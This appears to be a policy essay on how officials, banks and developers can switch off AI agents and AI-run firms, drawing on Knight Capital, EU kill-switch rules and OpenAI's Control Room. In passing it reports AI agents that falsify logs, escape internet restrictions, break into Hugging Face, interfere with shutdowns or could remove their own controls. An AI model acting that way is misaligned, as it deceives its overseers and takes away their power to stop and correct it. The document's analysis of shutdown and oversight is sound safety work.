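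Even the developer of a closed model may be unable to shut it down. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a model, adapts it for hacking work and runs it in a rented data centre. The agent breaks into hundreds of organisations and gives its owner false logs. The developer can't switch it off, because the licence gives it no control over the adapted agent or the machines. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the companies involved won't act voluntarily, the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts. A judge can do this with a restraining order that names the firm and its data centre.

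South Korea and Vietnam have powers that officials could use against such a firm without a lawsuit. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require developers, providers or users of an AI service to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent danger to life or limb. Officials could give that order to the cold store itself. Perez doubts this would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the whole government with no dedicated body to use it. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, lets the responsible agencies require that a system be suspended when a serious incident occurs. Delaware's draft would let an official suspend the firm itself, but only if its owner had volunteered for the sandbox.

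## What has to be switched off, and what does stopping break?

An official who orders an AI-run firm to stop has to choose what to switch off, because the firm's software, money and contracts don't all stop together. The invoice-checking firm's agent, for example, writes payment reminders, but an ordinary program emails them at nine every morning. If the model's developer cuts the agent off at midnight because of the faulty update, the program will still send any mistaken reminders the agent has already queued.

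### Six separate switches

The speeds in this table are rough, and they assume that whoever holds the switch has already decided to use it.

| What stops | Who holds the switch | Speed | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | The developer or cloud provider, or the founder if she runs the model herself | Seconds to minutes | Scheduled programs, and the agent if it can switch to another model |
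| Running processes | The founder or the cloud provider | Seconds to minutes | Copies on other machines |
| Passwords and keys | Whoever issued them, such as a bank or software supplier | Minutes to hours | The agent, with any access that nobody cancelled |
| Bank and payment accounts | The bank or payment company | Minutes to hours | The agent, until its prepaid computing time runs out |
| Power to contract | The founder or a court | As soon as suppliers hear about it | Existing contracts, and perhaps new ones with suppliers who haven't heard |
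| Legal existence | The state or a court | Usually months | The software, and claims against the firm |

For the invoice firm, the best thing to switch off is probably the password to its email service. Cancelling the password would stop the reminders but let the agent keep checking invoices. Freezing the bank account would be worse, because the reminders would continue and the firm couldn't send refunds.

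Nobody can cancel a password without knowing it exists, and an agent that opens its own accounts may hold dozens that the founder has never seen. The key to a cryptocurrency account is harder to disable because no company issued it or can cancel it. Unchangeable code, such as the Tornado Cash pools, cannot be switched off.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Automated trading is the best-tested precedent, because trading firms have long let software make binding deals faster than people can follow. Knight Capital, a broker in New Jersey, handled about 10% of trading in American shares. On August 1, 2012, its software ran out of control. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, published its findings in a 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight neither admitted nor denied them.

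Knight used a program called SMARS to split its customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. Knight stopped using one of the program's features, Power Peg, in 2003 but left it on the servers. A counter had once made Power Peg stop when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to seven servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. When customers' orders reached the eighth server on August 1, they started Power Peg, which kept trading long after it had filled them. In about 45 minutes Knight turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades. This left it holding $3.5 billion of unwanted shares, and it had sold short $3.15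 billion of others. It lost over $460 million.

Knight's staff had some warning. Starting at 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight had never linked that account to any control that could block orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display the limit.

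Knight's engineers then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started Power Peg on those servers too. According to the SEC, Knight had no procedure for handling a serious incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight already had an automatic cut-off for some strategies in one of its trading groups, so it knew how to build one.

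Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the market access rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3% of what the fault had already cost the firm. Knight had a very strong financial reason to prevent the accident and still failed to, so liability alone may not be enough even for a firm that can pay.

### Kill switches for trading firms

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. They must have controls that block orders that exceed credit or capital limits, or whose price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. The rule also covers customers who trade through the broker's connection. A similar rule could work for AI-run firms by requiring banks to cap what an agent can spend in an hour,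 even if the agent's owner objects.

The rule had applied to Knight for about a year when Power Peg started. Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm met it, but the department's assessment mostly listed existing controls and did not cover what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Because of a drafting error, the chief executive had certified only that Knight had "processes" for complying. The SEC found that a simple written requirement to double-check the installation could have prevented the episode.

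European rules cover stopping in more detail. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires trading firms to have a "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange. A firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader or client produced each order. After a set number of repeated trades, the system must shut itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Alerts must appear within five seconds, and someone who doesn't answer to the trader must also monitor the algorithm.

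According to *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, one decision must be enough for a firm to withdraw all its orders, or any group of them, at once, though the firm doesn't need a single button that controls everything. A founder could apply the same test to her own firm by asking whether one phone call would stop every copy of the agent.

Exchanges can also cancel a firm's unexecuted orders. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) allows this when the firm asks because it is technically unable to cancel them itself, when there are mistaken duplicates, or after a regulator suspends the firm. This backup would be valuable for AI-run firms, whose owners may be asleep or missing when something goes wrong.

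A kill switch of this kind doesn't undo anything. It could have ended Knight's buying within minutes, but Knight would still have owned the shares it had bought by then. Similarly, stopping the invoice agent wouldn't return money that customers had already sent.

Direct evidence that these rules reduce accidents is hard to find. Knight's failure shows that a firm can be subject to a rule for a year without meeting its main requirements, but it is weak evidence about firms that do meet them. Enforcement also varies within Europe. ESMA (2026) issued a briefing for national regulators in February because they supervised algorithmic trading differently, including the controls that block bad orders.

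Trading firms are also unusually easy to stop. Their orders go through a limited number of exchanges in a standard format, and cancelling an order that nobody has accepted costs little. An AI-run firm, by contrast, might have half-finished work for hundreds of customers.

### What a sudden stop costs

Suppose the cold store's agent is ignoring pressure alarms, and on Friday night somebody notices and shuts down the whole firm. If the agent was the only thing running the compressors, the food starts to thaw. Lorry drivers arrive on Saturday and find nobody who can release their goods. The electricity company doesn't get its monthly payment, and a small repair business that was counting on $8,000 from the firm can't pay its staff.

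Stopping the agent can also destroy evidence. If the cloud provider deletes the agent's rented computer, it may erase recent logs and whatever the agent was working on. Pausing the computer and copying its contents would be better, since investigators will want to know why the agent distrusted the alarms. If the provider closes the account over an unpaid bill, it may delete the remaining data a few weeks later.

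People hesitate because of these consequences, and also because they may not be sure that stopping is their job. In September 2026 a model that OpenAI was training found a gap in its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI blamed "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

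OpenAI had announced a sensible rule against this kind of delay only a month earlier. If an alert suggested that a model had probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff were to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). This default helps because staff can act without first proving that there is a disaster. But September's delay suggests that a company also has to rehearse the rule. The owner of a small AI-run firm may have to decide alone whether to shut down her only source of income.

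### When is stopping worth it?

A simple calculation can help. Let C be the cost of stopping, which the firm and its customers bear even if the alarm proves false. Let H be the harm that a successful stop would prevent, p the probability of that harm if nobody acts, and e the probability that the stop works. Stopping prevents peH of harm on average, so it is worth doing when peH is greater than C. In other words, stop when:

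p > C / (eH)

Suppose that closing the cold store suddenly would cost $2 million in spoiled food and broken contracts, and an ammonia leak would cause $50 million of harm. If the stop is certain to work, the threshold is $2 million divided by $50 million, or 4%. If the stop works only half the time, the threshold doubles to 8%. AI models in controlled tests have sometimes interfered with shutdowns, so e, the probability that the stop works, should be set lower for a switch that the agent can reach.

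A threshold of 4% means accepting many false alarms. Suppose each alarm has a 5% chance of being real. Stopping for twenty such alarms would cost $40 million and, on average, prevent one $50 million leak, so it is worth stopping every time. But whoever presses the button will be wrong about 19 times out of 20, and customers with thawed food will complain each time. This may help explain why people didn't use an available stop in 340 of the cases that Perez studied. An employer that wants its staff to use the switch shouldn't punish them for honest false alarms.

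The firm's own threshold can be much higher. If the cold store had only $5 million to lose and had to bear the whole $2 million cost of stopping, stopping would save it money only if the chance of a leak exceeded 40%. Between 4% and 40%, a purely self-interested owner would leave the agent on even though the neighbours would want it off. That gap is a strong reason to give somebody outside the firm the power to switch it off.

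Nobody can estimate the formula's p precisely in an emergency, and averages are a poor guide if H includes deaths or an irreversible accident. H also shrinks as the harm happens. After 40 minutes, most of Knight's bad trades had probably already gone through, so a stop could prevent much less than it could have in the first minute. Checking may be better than stopping if a quick check would settle the matter before much more harm occurs. Knight's staff spent their time looking for the cause with the system still connected, when they should have disconnected it first.

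### Making a stop cheaper

Lowering C makes it reasonable to act on weaker evidence. To lower it, the cold store could pay an engineer to be on call to run the refrigeration by hand. It could leave money for a month's electricity and wages with an outside lawyer, who could pay them even if a court froze the firm's account. It could also keep copies of its contracts, customer list and logs, and a list of every password the agent holds, where the agent can't change them.

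Delaware's draft would make applicants write wind-down plans, but an untested plan may fail when it is needed. The European Commission's regulation on algorithmic trading is stricter. A trading firm must be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorder in the market, must have another way to manage its outstanding orders, and must test these arrangements every year. The equivalent test for the cold store would be for the engineer to run the building without the agent for one weekend a year.

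A partial stop can be even cheaper. The engineer could take control of the valves and compressors and let the agent keep answering customers and booking deliveries. Suppose the full wind-down plan reduces the cost of a complete stop to $500,000, while handing over the valves costs $100,000 but prevents only 80% of leaks, because the engineer may arrive too late.

| Kind of stop | Cost | Chance that it works | Worth doing when the risk exceeds |
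|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, with no plan | $2 million | 100% | 4% |
| Complete, with no plan and an unreliable switch | $2 million | 50% | 8% |
| Complete, with a wind-down plan | $500,000 | 100% | 1% |
| Engineer takes over the valves | $100,000 | 80% | 0.25% |

These thresholds show when each stop is better than doing nothing, but not which stop is best. At a 10% risk, a complete stop with no plan costs $2 million and prevents $5 million of expected harm, a gain of $3 million. Handing over the valves costs $100,000 and prevents $4 million, a gain of $3.9 million, so the partial stop is better. Without a plan, the complete stop becomes better only when the risk passes 19%. A plan costs money every year, but it lowers that threshold to 4%.

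OpenAI stopped part of its work after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It paused research in which models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then restored a more limited way to run code and assessed each piece of work before letting it resume. In August it was still running smaller training jobs and holding back its largest one, according to Help Net Security. Even so, OpenAI said that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. OpenAI has enough income to withstand such delays, but a firm that charges $40 a month for its software might not survive two weeks without sales.

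An operator can stop one of an AI agent's jobs without stopping the others only if the agent's access to each job can be cancelled separately. If the agent books deliveries through the same account that controls the valves, cancelling that account stops both. The automation contractor should therefore give the agent a separate login for each job when setting up the system, because there will be no time to do it during a leak.

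### OpenAI's 35 seconds

OpenAI now has a much faster switch, Control Room, inside its own research systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that it can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI announced the system on November 9.

Every research job gets an identification number from Control Room. Whenever the job requests output from a model, it sends the number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine checks with Control Room and refuses the request if somebody has stopped the job. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the 35-second delay comes from temporarily stored approvals, which OpenAI needs to handle so many requests. The company is trying to eliminate the delay. At Knight's average rate of loss, 35 seconds would have cost about $6 million.

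OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because researchers write the code for their own jobs and change it often, so the stop works even if a job's code is faulty or doesn't respond to an instruction to shut down. The job's other software may keep running without the model, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. That may do little harm in a research cluster, but at the invoice firm the software left running would include the program that sends the reminders at nine.

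The 35 seconds also don't include the time it takes to decide to use the switch. In September that decision took hours, so a faster switch would have saved very little time unless the automatic order to use it had worked.

If Control Room fails, the engines refuse every request, which engineers call "fail closed". According to Diario TI, all research jobs using OpenAI's most advanced models already worked this way in November. This is a good choice for research, where an unnecessary stop mainly wastes time and money. It would be riskier for thousands of businesses that depended on one control service, because a fault there would stop all their agents at once. Each business would need equipment that stays safe without its agent, such as compressors with their own simple controls.

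Control Room covers OpenAI's research. The company has separate systems for taking down the models it sells to customers, but it hasn't said how fast they work. It could presumably build something like Control Room for customers, because their requests also go through its computers. If the invoice firm's agent used an OpenAI model, OpenAI could then refuse the agent's requests without the founder's cooperation.

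That wouldn't work if the founder downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on her own machines. Her inference engine wouldn't need permission from OpenAI or anyone else to run. She could install her own version of Control Room, as a careful founder might, but she or an agent with administrator access to the machine could remove it. Nobody would scan her machines for engines that lack the check, the way OpenAI continually scans its own systems.

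Somebody would then have to stop such a firm through its bank, its internet connection or the machine itself. At the cold store, a fire inspector could unplug the agent's computer in seconds if it was in the building and she knew which one it was. She would also need to be sure that unplugging it wouldn't cut power to the valves.
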